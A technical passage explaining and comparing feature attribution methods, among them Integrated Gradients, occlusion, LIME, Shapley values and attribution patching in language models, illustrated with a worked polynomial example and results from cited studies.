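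The table shows how several methods handle different terms at (1, 2). Where there are two numbers, the first is for x1. *Occlusion* resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output changes.

| Method | x2², worth 4 | 3·x1·x2, worth 6 | x1·x2², worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the baseline | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 8 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 8 |
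| Occlusion | 4 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 3 and 3 | 4/3 and 8/3 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

With a zero baseline, gradient × input multiplies each term by the feature's exponent, and Integrated Gradients divides each result by the sum of that term's exponents. Gradient × input uses slopes at the input. Deng and colleagues describe it as keeping only a feature's first-order term, but the terms of their expansion use slopes at the baseline. In the running example, the method gives 8 and 14, while their description would give 2 and 0.

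Three proposed principles require a good method to explain nearly all of the expansion, give no part of an effect to features outside it, and divide the full effect of every interaction among its features. Occlusion fails because it assigns a total of 12 to an interaction worth 6. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale and Shapley values all pass, so the principles do not determine whether a value of 4 for x1·x2² should be split between x1 and x2 as 4/3 and 8/3 or as 2 and 2.

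An argument for the equal split is that it does not depend on how a feature is encoded, whereas Integrated Gradients does. If the feature is the square of x2 instead of x2, the term becomes a product of two features with exponent one, and Integrated Gradients divides it into 2 and 2, although the model makes the same predictions. However, the equal split ignores how the output rises between the baseline and the input, which Integrated Gradients takes into account.

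The size of a Taylor interaction does not depend on derivatives at all. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that these interactions match those of a functional ANOVA, a statistical decomposition into main effects and interactions, if missing features take their baseline values. For two features, four outputs are enough:

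f(1, 2) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 2) + f(0, 0) = 12 − 2 − 4 + 0 = 6

With (0, 1) as the baseline, the same calculation gives 12 − 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. The other 3 is now part of the main effect of x1, which rises to 5. So the baseline determines how much of the output counts as interaction, before any method divides that interaction up.

The four-output calculation also works for trees and ReLU networks, but the exponent rule needs a model with a Taylor series, which a ReLU network lacks at its kinks. Deng and colleagues tested their formulas on networks with smooth units, trained on handwritten digits. Attributions rebuilt from first- and second-order terms differed from the actual ones by less than 3% for all seven methods they tried. But their baselines were noisy copies of the input, so the test gives little evidence about distant baselines such as a blank image, where higher-order terms can matter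 more.

### Attribution patching in language models

No experiment can show whether dividing an ordinary prediction into 5 and 7 is better than dividing it into 2 and 10. Researchers who study the internals of language models ask how much the output would change if one component behaved differently, which is a narrower question with a measurable answer. The components are usually individual neurons or *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text.

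*Activation patching* measures the effect of an attention head directly. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. In a common test, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the second prompt swaps the names. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces the output of one head with its output on the other prompt, and lets the later layers recompute. The change in a score, such as the log probability of "Mary", is the effect of that head.

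Every component needs its own run. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 has 1,024, and there are far more neurons than heads. *Attribution patching* therefore estimates the effects with a first-order Taylor approximation, in which the features are the activations of the components:

estimated effect = slope of the score × change in the activation

A head's output is a list of numbers, so the product is a dot product. One backward pass gives the slopes for all components. Each component's effect is estimated with the others held fixed, so, as with occlusion, the effects need not sum to the full difference between the two prompts.

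Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with the measured effects. They split the error of each estimate into the second-order term and what is left after it:

error = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives. The term ½·δᵀHδ is the second-order term of the previous section in matrix notation. The error that remains after including it is at most L·|δ|³/6, where L is an upper limit on how fast the curvature changes along the path. This error therefore shrinks with the cube of the change, while the second-order term shrinks with the square. Zhang and Wang estimated L from three points on the path and found that the bound held for 82% of the cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. With the true L, the bound always holds for a smooth model, but an estimate from three points can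 easily be too low.

### A score for unreliable estimates

The second-order term indicates which estimates deserve suspicion. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and call the result the *reliability score*, although a high score means an unreliable estimate:

score = |½·δᵀHδ| / |first-order estimate|

Suppose that x1 and x2 in the running example are two activations of a single component. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the first-order estimate is 2 and the second-order term is 10, so the score is 5. Going the other way, the estimate is −22 and the second-order term is still 10, so the score is about 0.45. Both estimates miss the true change by 10, or 83% of its size. Because the score divides by the estimate, it is much higher when the estimate is too small in magnitude than when it is too large by the same amount.

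Both directions score above 0.3, one of the thresholds that Zhang and Wang recommend. On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off. The score did much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest true effects.

One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 would have missed it. The head's score of 1.32 was well above the threshold but did not capture the contribution of the higher-order terms, and the actual error was 3.4 times the estimated effect.

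### Adding the second-order term

One way to correct the estimate is to add the second-order term, which can be computed from the same score. The full Hessian would be far too large to compute for a language model, but the correction requires only the Hessian's product with δ. Software for training neural networks can compute this *Hessian-vector product* (HVP) by differentiating twice.

For the running example with δ = (1, 2), the first differentiation gives the slopes 2 + 3·x2 and 2·x2 + 3·x1. Multiplying them by 1 and 2 and adding gives 2 + 6·x1 + 7·x2. Its slopes, 6 and 7, form the Hessian-vector product. The second-order term is ½(6 × 1 + 7 × 2) = 10, as found earlier. Its two parts, 3 and 7, raise x1's first-order effect from 2 to 5 and x2's from 0 to 7. These results match Integrated Gradients, as they must for a quadratic function.

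Zhang and Wang argue that some earlier corrections were wrong to concentrate on the nonlinearity near the patched component, because the change also passes through every later part of the network. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the local curvature for the correction left an error of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

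Adding the second-order term can also increase the error when the change is large. One remedy is to divide the path into K equal steps and recompute the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². For example, all first and second derivatives of x1·x2² are zero at (0, 0), so a single correction from there gives 0 when the true value is 4. Two steps give 3, and five give 3.84.

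The next table has some of the results. The error is the average error over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Mary and John, and "facts" is the task of completing factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
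| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run |

The models in the study range from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step correction removed 82% of the error in the names task. On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error, and five steps brought it only slightly below its original level. The gains were also modest for facts, where five steps removed 6% to 23% of the error in the five models tested.

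The remaining errors are surprisingly large. By completeness, Integrated Gradients should recover the exact effect of a single component once it uses enough points, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Since the error did not shrink with more points, part of it probably comes from something other than a Taylor remainder. If so, corrections of this kind will not remove that part.

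In GPT-2's names task, the one-step correction improved the estimates but barely changed how well the overall ranking of heads agreed with the true ranking. It helped at the top-20 cutoff, which matters for deciding which heads belong to a mechanism, where the corrected ranking recovered all of the true top 20, up from 95%.

### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang report that on Pythia-410M, the one-step correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, while attribution patching alone took 0.8 seconds. Correcting only the high-scoring components takes less computation. On the names task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. A threshold of 0.3 saves more computation but loses much of the improvement. In three models, it selected between 7% and 19% of the components and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%, while correcting every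 attention head reduced it by 72% to 90%.

The comparison with Integrated Gradients is less clear. When both methods used what Zhang and Wang count as ten backward passes per head, the five-step correction was better on two of nine tasks and statistically tied with Integrated Gradients on the other seven. From calculus alone, Integrated Gradients should be more accurate if it takes its slopes at midpoints. For x1·x2², ten midpoints give 3.99, compared with 3.84 for five corrected steps.

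They nevertheless conclude that Integrated Gradients is infeasible for the larger models because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task, yet they report results on those models for a five-step correction that nominally needs the same compute. In an appendix, they attribute the correction's low compute to handling all components in one Hessian-vector product, but such a product generally mixes the components. If x1 and x2 are separate components, patching each alone from (0, 0) has effects of 2 and 4, so the first-order estimates of 2 and 0 need corrections of 0 and 4. The combined product gives 3 and 7 instead, because it includes the interaction between x1 and x2.

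This point does not affect the error reductions, which were measured against exact patching. It does affect the claimed savings in compute, and testing those would require both methods to estimate the same separate effects.

### Rival corrections

Several other methods change the backward pass instead of adding a second-order term. AtP* and GIM adjust how gradients flow through attention, and relevance patching replaces gradients with propagation coefficients, as the layer-wise methods do. Zhang and Wang tested AtP* and GIM on the attention heads of Pythia-410M. AtP* reduced the average error by 34%, GIM by 41% and their own correction by 77%. But for the five most important heads, GIM was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. They point out that GIM was designed for the faithfulness of whole circuits, which these results don't measure.

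Zhang and Wang evaluated circuits with the software from MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods. In five of six settings, the five-step correction beat attribution patching and a version of Integrated Gradients that moves all components together, on both of the benchmark's measures. In the names task on Gemma-2-2B, Integrated Gradients was clearly ahead on one measure, with 3.29 against 2.15.

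*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, a method that needs no second derivatives. Guided-AP patches a small sample of components exactly and calculates the error of the attribution patching estimate for each. On a single prompt, many of these errors have the same sign, so the method adds the sample's median error to every estimate it has not checked. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

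On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time entirely for exact measurements of the largest estimates. That is a demanding baseline because exact measurements correct some estimates perfectly. The improvement shows that the errors have a pattern worth learning, even without a theory of their source.

The pattern is stronger across prompts of the same task. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and their errors recurred from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues used exact measurements on some prompts to estimate each head's typical error, then used these estimates to correct the average effects on new prompts. For factual completion in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79%.

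The second-order correction also helped least on factual completion, but the results are not directly comparable, because averages over many prompts are easier to correct than effects on single prompts. Two of the three researchers behind Guided-AP also wrote the study of the second-order correction, so Guided-AP is a rival method but not an independent test of the earlier results. They estimate that when Guided-AP is used to correct averages, it makes up for the computation spent on its initial measurements within a few thousand prompts, so it is better suited to long analyses of one task than to explaining a single prediction.

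## Fitting a linear model to perturbed inputs

LIME builds an additive explanation without using slopes, by fitting a linear model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of one input. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the procedure for text and images:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the *superpixels* of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The black-box model may itself use quite different features.
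2. Switch off a random selection of the parts by deleting the words or greying out the superpixels. A list of ones and zeros, called a *mask*, records which parts remain.
3. Query the model on each altered copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original input.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks, using only a few of the parts.
6. Report the coefficients of that linear model as the attributions.

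The linear model g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is a mask and z is the altered copy that goes with it. The weights come from an exponential kernel,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance from the original input x and σ is the kernel's width. Together, the sampling of masks and the kernel define the neighbourhood. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short. It is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise.

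Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects K parts with the *Lasso*, a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many to zero. It then refits the selected parts by weighted least squares without the penalty. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction from a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

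Masking cannot reveal some model behaviour, whichever masks are used. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", greying out patches will not show that the tone is responsible, because the tone is not confined to any one patch.

### The neighbourhood changes the answer

In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2 at (1, 2), switching a feature off means setting it to zero. The four possible masks give outputs of 0 with both features off, 2 with only x1 on, 4 with only x2 on, and 12 with both on.

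If all four masks have equal weight, the coefficient of x1 is 5, the average of its effects when x2 is off (2) and when x2 is on (8). The coefficient of x2 is 7, the average of 4 and 10, and the intercept is −1.5. The linear model predicts −1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and 10.5, missing every output by 1.5. Its R², the share of the variation in the outputs that it reproduces, is 1 − 9/83, or about 0.89.

Now suppose D² is the number of features switched off. A narrower kernel reduces the weight of the mask with both features off much faster than the weights of the other masks.

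| Kernel | Weight, one off | Weight, both off | x1 | x2 | Intercept | Value at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 | −1.5 | 10.5 |
| σ = 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 6.4 | 8.4 | −3.2 | 11.6 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 7.9 | 9.9 | −5.8 | 12.0 |
| Both-off mask ignored | 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 | −6 | 12 |

In the last row, the linear model fits the other three outputs exactly. Its coefficients are the occlusion values, 8 for x1 and 10 for x2, since switching off x1 lowers the output from 12 to 4 and switching off x2 lowers it from 12 to 2. The black-box model and its prediction are the same in every row, but the attribution of x1 ranges from 5 to 8.

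A better fit near the input does not guarantee a better explanation. The fit with coefficients 8 and 10 reproduces the prediction exactly, but it gives an output of −6 with both features off, when the actual output is 0. The fit with coefficients 5 and 7 is off by 1.5 everywhere, but its coefficients add up to 12, the correct difference between the outputs with both features on and both off. Equal weights do not always give the correct total. For a product of three features that equals 8 when all are on and 0 otherwise, they give each feature 2, for a total of 6 instead of 8.

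LIME can report how well its linear model fits the black box's predictions on the perturbed inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing that figure to the user. A reader who saw an R² of 0.89 would know that something is missing, but not that it is an interaction worth half the prediction.

### A fitted slope and a Taylor slope

LIME's masks only switch features on and off. A linear model can also be fitted to copies of the input in which each feature is shifted by a small random amount. This gives one slope per feature, as a Taylor approximation does. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* that the two slopes measure different things. A fitted slope describes the trend over a range the user selects, while a Taylor slope depends only on the model and the point, so the user can't adjust its scale.

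They illustrate this with a wavy curve whose Taylor lines at 0.4 and 0.5 have very different slopes, while a line fitted between 0 and 1 follows the general trend. Similarly, the ripple 0.01·sin(1000·x1) from the earlier sections can shift the Taylor slope for x1 by up to 10, but it shifts the slope of a line fitted over an interval of length 1 by at most about 0.0001.

The choice of scale then becomes part of the explanation, as the step size did when T-Explainer estimated slopes for a decision tree. But a wider range does not always change the slopes. In the running example, the fitted slopes at (1, 2) stay at 8 and 7 for any amount of Gaussian noise, as they did with SmoothGrad. Only the average squared error over the neighbourhood grows. It equals 11 times the fourth power of the noise's standard deviation, which is 0.0011 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 11 for a standard deviation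 of 1.

The error also depends on how the model was trained. Plumb and colleagues trained neural networks with an extra penalty for being hard to fit locally. On a dataset of house prices, the penalty reduced LIME's average squared error from 0.14 to 0.057, and the networks predicted prices about as well as those trained without it. Only people who train the model themselves can use this method.

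### What LIME's coefficients converge to

As the number of perturbed copies grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives these values for tabular data, where the procedure is more complicated than for text. LIME divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. It draws new values from all four bins, and the mask records a 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original.

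For a linear model, their formula for the limit amounts to

coefficient = slope × (average of the feature inside the box − average outside it)

where both averages use LIME's weights. The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, which Garreau and von Luxburg count as good news: LIME finds features that matter. But the factor in brackets depends on the kernel width, and it can be zero. In that case the feature disappears from the explanation however strongly the model depends on it.

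Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the model's slope for it is 1, and its value in the input is 0.6. The box runs from 0 to 0.67. The analysis uses the kernel exp(−distance²/(2·width²)), with distances measured between the actual inputs, not between masks. The formula gives a coefficient of 0.29 for a width of 2, zero for a width of 0.88, and −0.25 for a width of 0.5. At a width of 0.5, most of the nearby values outside the box lie above it, so being inside the box goes with a lower prediction, and a reader who took the coefficient for a slope would get the slope's sign wrong.

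The standard software measures distance between masks. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed that version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They again found that when the model is linear, the surrogate's coefficients are proportional to the model's, and that features a model ignores get coefficients of zero. For models that split the input space into regions, as trees do, they found artifacts that can mislead.

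*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) considers linear models that use each word's TF-IDF value, which measures how often the word occurs in the document, adjusted for how common it is elsewhere. For these models, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, the coefficient of a superpixel resembles the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients attributions. In the running example, equal weights likewise gave 5 and 7, the same as Integrated Gradients. So on text and images, LIME's coefficients are closer to contributions than to slopes.

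### Different answers from repeated runs

Each run uses a finite random sample, so its coefficients differ from the infinite-sample limit and from those of other runs. For linear models, Garreau and von Luxburg bound the gap from the limit by a quantity inversely proportional to the square root of the number of perturbed inputs, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

The running example shows one source of this variation. Suppose a run draws eight random masks and gets "both on" three times, "both off" once, and each of the other two masks twice. An unweighted fit gives 5.9 for x1 and 7.9 for x2. If the counts of "both on" and "both off" were swapped, the fit would give 4.1 and 6.1.

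Without the interaction, the coefficients would not differ between runs. The outputs of 2·x1 + x2² are 0, 2, 4 and 6, and a linear model in the masks fits them exactly, so any sample with enough different masks gives the coefficients 2 and 4. Large differences between runs of a mask-based explanation are therefore a sign that the model is not additive in the chosen parts. For tables, the values drawn within each box also differ between runs, which adds further variation.

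*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies, including DLIME, which replaces random sampling with fixed neighbourhoods; S-LIME, which uses hypothesis tests; and BayLIME, which fits a Bayesian linear model. Fixing the random seed also makes runs identical, but it doesn't bring the coefficients any closer to the limit.

### Eight methods as fits to different neighbourhoods

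The dependence on the neighbourhood extends well beyond LIME. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the black box around one input. They call this *local function approximation*:

g* = the model g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over ξ

Here G is a class of readable models, ξ is a random perturbation of the input x, and ℓ is a loss that measures how far g is from f at the perturbed input. The methods differ in their perturbations and loss. Some losses compare the outputs of f and g, while others compare their slopes, an approach Han and colleagues call *gradient matching*.

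The table gives the attributions of x1 and x2 for the running example at (1, 2), with zero as the baseline. The fits to masks include an intercept.

| Method | Perturbation | Loss compares | x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 8 and 7 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Slopes | 8 and 7 |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs | 8 and 7 |
| Gradient × input | Scaling by a factor near 1 | Slopes | 8 and 14 |
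| Integrated Gradients | Scaling by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 5 and 7 |
| LIME, equal weights | Random masks | Outputs | 5 and 7 |
| KernelSHAP | Masks with Shapley weights | Outputs | 5 and 7 |
| Occlusion | One feature off at a time | Changes in output | 8 and 10 |

The gradient methods follow from fitting the slopes of g to those of f over many perturbed inputs. The average squared error is smallest when the slopes of g equal the average slopes of f. Averaging over Gaussian noise gives SmoothGrad. If the perturbation instead multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, the average is taken along the line from zero to the input. The chain rule adds a multiplication by the input, which gives Integrated Gradients.

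*C-LIME* is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features in place of switching them off. Its best slope for a feature is the average of the output times that feature's noise, divided by the variance of the noise. A result known as Stein's lemma says this equals the average slope, so C-LIME converges to SmoothGrad. In the running example, the output near (1, 2) is

12 + 8·e1 + 7·e2 + e2² + 3·e1·e2

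where e1 and e2 are the noise. Multiplying by e1 and averaging leaves only 8 times the variance, so the slope is 8. C-LIME gets there from outputs alone, while SmoothGrad needs the gradient.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not fit the framework, because they can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Their attributions therefore cannot be an approximation to the function alone.

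### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any model in G can achieve over the whole input space. For any explanation, however well it fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood of the same input in which its worst-case loss is at least d.

To prove this, we take the input where the explanation's loss is highest and use the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood. The explanation's highest loss on this line is then its highest loss anywhere. Because the explanation is in G, this loss is at least d by definition.

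On the four masks of the running example, the linear model fitted with equal weights has a maximum error of 1.5, and every other linear model has a larger one. The occlusion values fit three masks exactly but are off by 6 on the fourth.

The theorem is less restrictive than its name suggests. It concerns the worst input, which may be very far from x, where nobody expects a local explanation to apply. It also does not establish which of two methods is better in a particular neighbourhood of interest. In practice, there is no point in asking for the best explanation until the neighbourhood is specified. Once the neighbourhood and the loss are fixed, the best explanation is the one that minimises the loss there.

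### Recovering a linear model

Han and colleagues propose a test they call *model recovery* to help people choose a method. If the black box is a linear model, the method should return that model.

For continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass because they return the linear model's coefficients. The other methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. In the earlier example of the two investments, these methods would return the contributions instead of the sensitivities. Han and colleagues confirmed the pattern with linear models trained on two real datasets.

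Calling this a failure is harsh, because dividing by the inputs recovers the coefficients. Han and colleagues show that, for a linear model, a small change to the loss would make these methods pass. The test is therefore no reason to avoid them for questions about contributions.

Their other, more serious objection is that a mask only compares the feature's actual value with zero, so it misses how the function behaves in between. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all assign x no effect at x = 1. Methods that add noise to x would detect the steep slope there.

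Passing the test guarantees little about how a method performs on the models people need explained, since those are not linear. The test is more useful for finding out whether a method reports slopes or contributions.

### Why methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed data scientists and found that 84% had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction in their daily work. They named this the *disagreement problem*. They say practitioners lack principled metrics for judging which of the conflicting explanations is reliable.

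Viewing the methods as local function approximations explains much of the conflict between them. In the table above, the ratio of x2's attribution to x1's ranges from 0.9 for the plain gradient to 1.75 for gradient × input, so the more important feature changes from x1 to x2. The attributions are all calculated correctly, but the methods fit the same function in different neighbourhoods or match different properties of it.

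Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks that predict either a country's life expectancy from 20 features or an applicant's loan repayment from 24. They compared seven of the methods on 100 predictions. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations to each other, and so did the other five methods, as expected, since the first two measure slopes and the others measure contributions.

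They then tested how well each method identified unimportant features by perturbing the features it ranked lowest and measuring how little the prediction changed. The methods in the larger group did best when the perturbation set features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when it added Gaussian noise. A benchmark that perturbs inputs therefore favours explanations fitted to the same kind of perturbation, so a developer can influence which method wins by choosing the test.

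*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead adds agreement between explanation methods to the black box's training objective. This can reduce the number of conflicting explanations a company has to account for, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. For example, the mask-based methods all give the same wrong explanation of sin(πx) at x = 1. Training also can't remove every disagreement, because slopes and contributions differ even for a linear model.

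### Context passages and prompt components

*ContextCite* (2024) applies the same procedure to language models, treating passages in the model's context as the parts, to find which ones led it to write a particular statement. As *AttriBoT* (2024) summarises the method, ContextCite draws random masks over the passages, removes the passages that each mask switches off, and measures how probable the original response is without them. It then converts these probabilities to log-odds, fits a Lasso regression that predicts them from the masks, and uses each passage's weight as its attribution.

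Each mask needs only one forward pass, because the model scores an existing response rather than generating a new one, but the number of masks still matters when the context is long. ContextCite relies on most statements depending on only a few passages, a setting that suits the Lasso. It tests this assumption with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a news summarisation dataset and 1,000 from a question-answering dataset, counting a passage as relevant to a sentence if removing it alone changes the sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. It also measures the surrogate's error for different numbers of masks and reports that a small number is enough for a faithful surrogate.

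*AttriBoT* describes ContextCite as an approximation to occlusion, which removes one passage at a time. The two methods' scores can differ considerably. Suppose two passages state the same fact, and the log-odds of the response are 4 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. A linear fit to all four masks, weighted equally, gives each passage a score of 2. The linear fit is more useful for tracing the source of a claim, because occlusion would suggest that neither passage mattered.

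A context with many passages has too many possible masks to test them all. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, chose a problem small enough to test every combination. They gave two language models the query "3+2=", preceded by one of seven instructions or none, and by any subset of ten worked examples. Five of the ten examples were wrong. There were 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts. The score for each prompt was the probability of the answer "5" divided by its probability for the query alone.

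A linear fit with 17 components had an adjusted R² of 0.72 for Mistral-7B and 0.76 for GPT-OSS-20B. The fit used every prompt, so none of the unexplained variance came from sampling. Adding interactions between up to four examples raised these values to 0.85 and 0.80. Two wrong examples together usually did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

The intercepts of these linear fits can differ substantially from the true baseline. The score for the query alone is 1 by definition, but the fits predict 1.60 for Mistral-7B and 3.32 for GPT-OSS-20B. Lauziere and colleagues treat the intercept as the baseline and express the coefficients as percentages of it. They report that the wrong example "2+2=3" lowers Mistral-7B's score by 0.586, or 36.5%, but this is 58.6% of the true baseline. The running example also had this discrepancy, with an intercept of −1.5 and a true baseline output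 of 0.

### Fluent replacements for deleted words

Deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical. For example, removing "The" and "was" from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond to the broken grammar as well as to the missing words, and LIME will attribute the whole change in output to the words, however the masks are weighted.

*LIME-LLM* uses a language model to replace the masked words. For each mask, the model writes one new sentence, in which it must keep the words that are switched on. The replacements should preserve the classifier's original label in half the sentences and push it towards a different one in the rest. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear model to the masks as usual, but with only 20 sentences, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier method, LLiMe, lets the language model paraphrase the whole sentence,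 which changes many words at once and makes their effects hard to separate.

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for film reviews, hate speech and grammatical acceptability, using 50 sentences for each. People had marked the words that justified the correct label. The score is the probability that an explanation ranks a randomly chosen marked word above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

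| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest score in every column, but LIME's scores are suspiciously low. Random rankings would score about 0.5, and reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.664 for hate speech and 0.745 for grammar, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. So LIME's attributions contain a lot of information about the marked words, but with the wrong sign. Perhaps deleting words affects these classifiers in an unexpected direction, or perhaps the evaluation used the attributions for the wrong class. Until the cause is known, the reported improvements of 87% and 135% over LIME on these tasks are hard to interpret.

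Mihaila and colleagues describe the results as gains in fidelity, but the scores measure agreement with human annotators. An explanation that correctly exposed a classifier's reliance on "Posting" would score badly, because no annotator would mark that word. LIME-LLM may also have an advantage unrelated to the classifier. It prioritizes masking words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words, and its prompt describes the task, so the explanation can reflect which words the language model treats as important.

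The replacements also change what the coefficients measure. Deleting "bad" measures the word's contribution relative to its absence, while replacing it with "great" measures it relative to its opposite. The second difference will usually be larger. Each sentence the language model writes is in effect a new baseline, and the coefficients average over baselines the reader never sees.

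## Dividing a prediction with Shapley values

LIME's coefficients depend on the weights given to the masks, and the method has no principled way to choose those weights. To find one, Lundberg and Lee used the rule from cooperative game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In an explanation, the features are the players, and the payoff is the prediction minus the baseline prediction.

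The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average marginal contribution over all orders of adding features. The calculation starts with no features known, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. In the running example at (1, 2), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the model outputs 0 with no features, 2 with x1 alone, 4 with x2 alone and 12 with both.

| Order | x1 adds | x2 adds |
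|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 2 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| x2 first | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 |

With p features there are p! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. Feature i joins immediately after the features in a set S in |S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! of the orders, because the members of S can come in any order before it and the remaining features in any order after it. Grouping the orders in this way gives the usual formula:

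φi = Σ [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · (v(S and i) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known.

The Shapley value of x1 is 5, its main effect of 2 plus half of the interaction of 6. The value of x2 is 7, its main effect of 4 plus the other half. Shapley values always assign each of k interacting features 1/k of their interaction. A product, for example, contributes nothing until the last of its features is added, and each feature is equally likely to be last. The product x1·x2², which equals 4 at (1, 2), therefore splits into 2 for each feature, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns 4/3 to x1 and 8/3 to x2.

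*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) links the two answers with a single construction. It splits the change in each feature into m equal steps and treats every step as a separate player. For x1·x2², the total share of x1's steps is 2 when m = 1, 1.67 when m = 2 and 1.4 when m = 10. As m grows, this share approaches the 4/3 of Integrated Gradients. The two methods therefore differ in whether each feature changes all at once or gradually.

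### The axioms and what they leave open

Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the values sum to the whole payoff. For attributions, this is completeness.
- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every set receive the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any set receives zero.
- *Linearity*: the values for a sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game.

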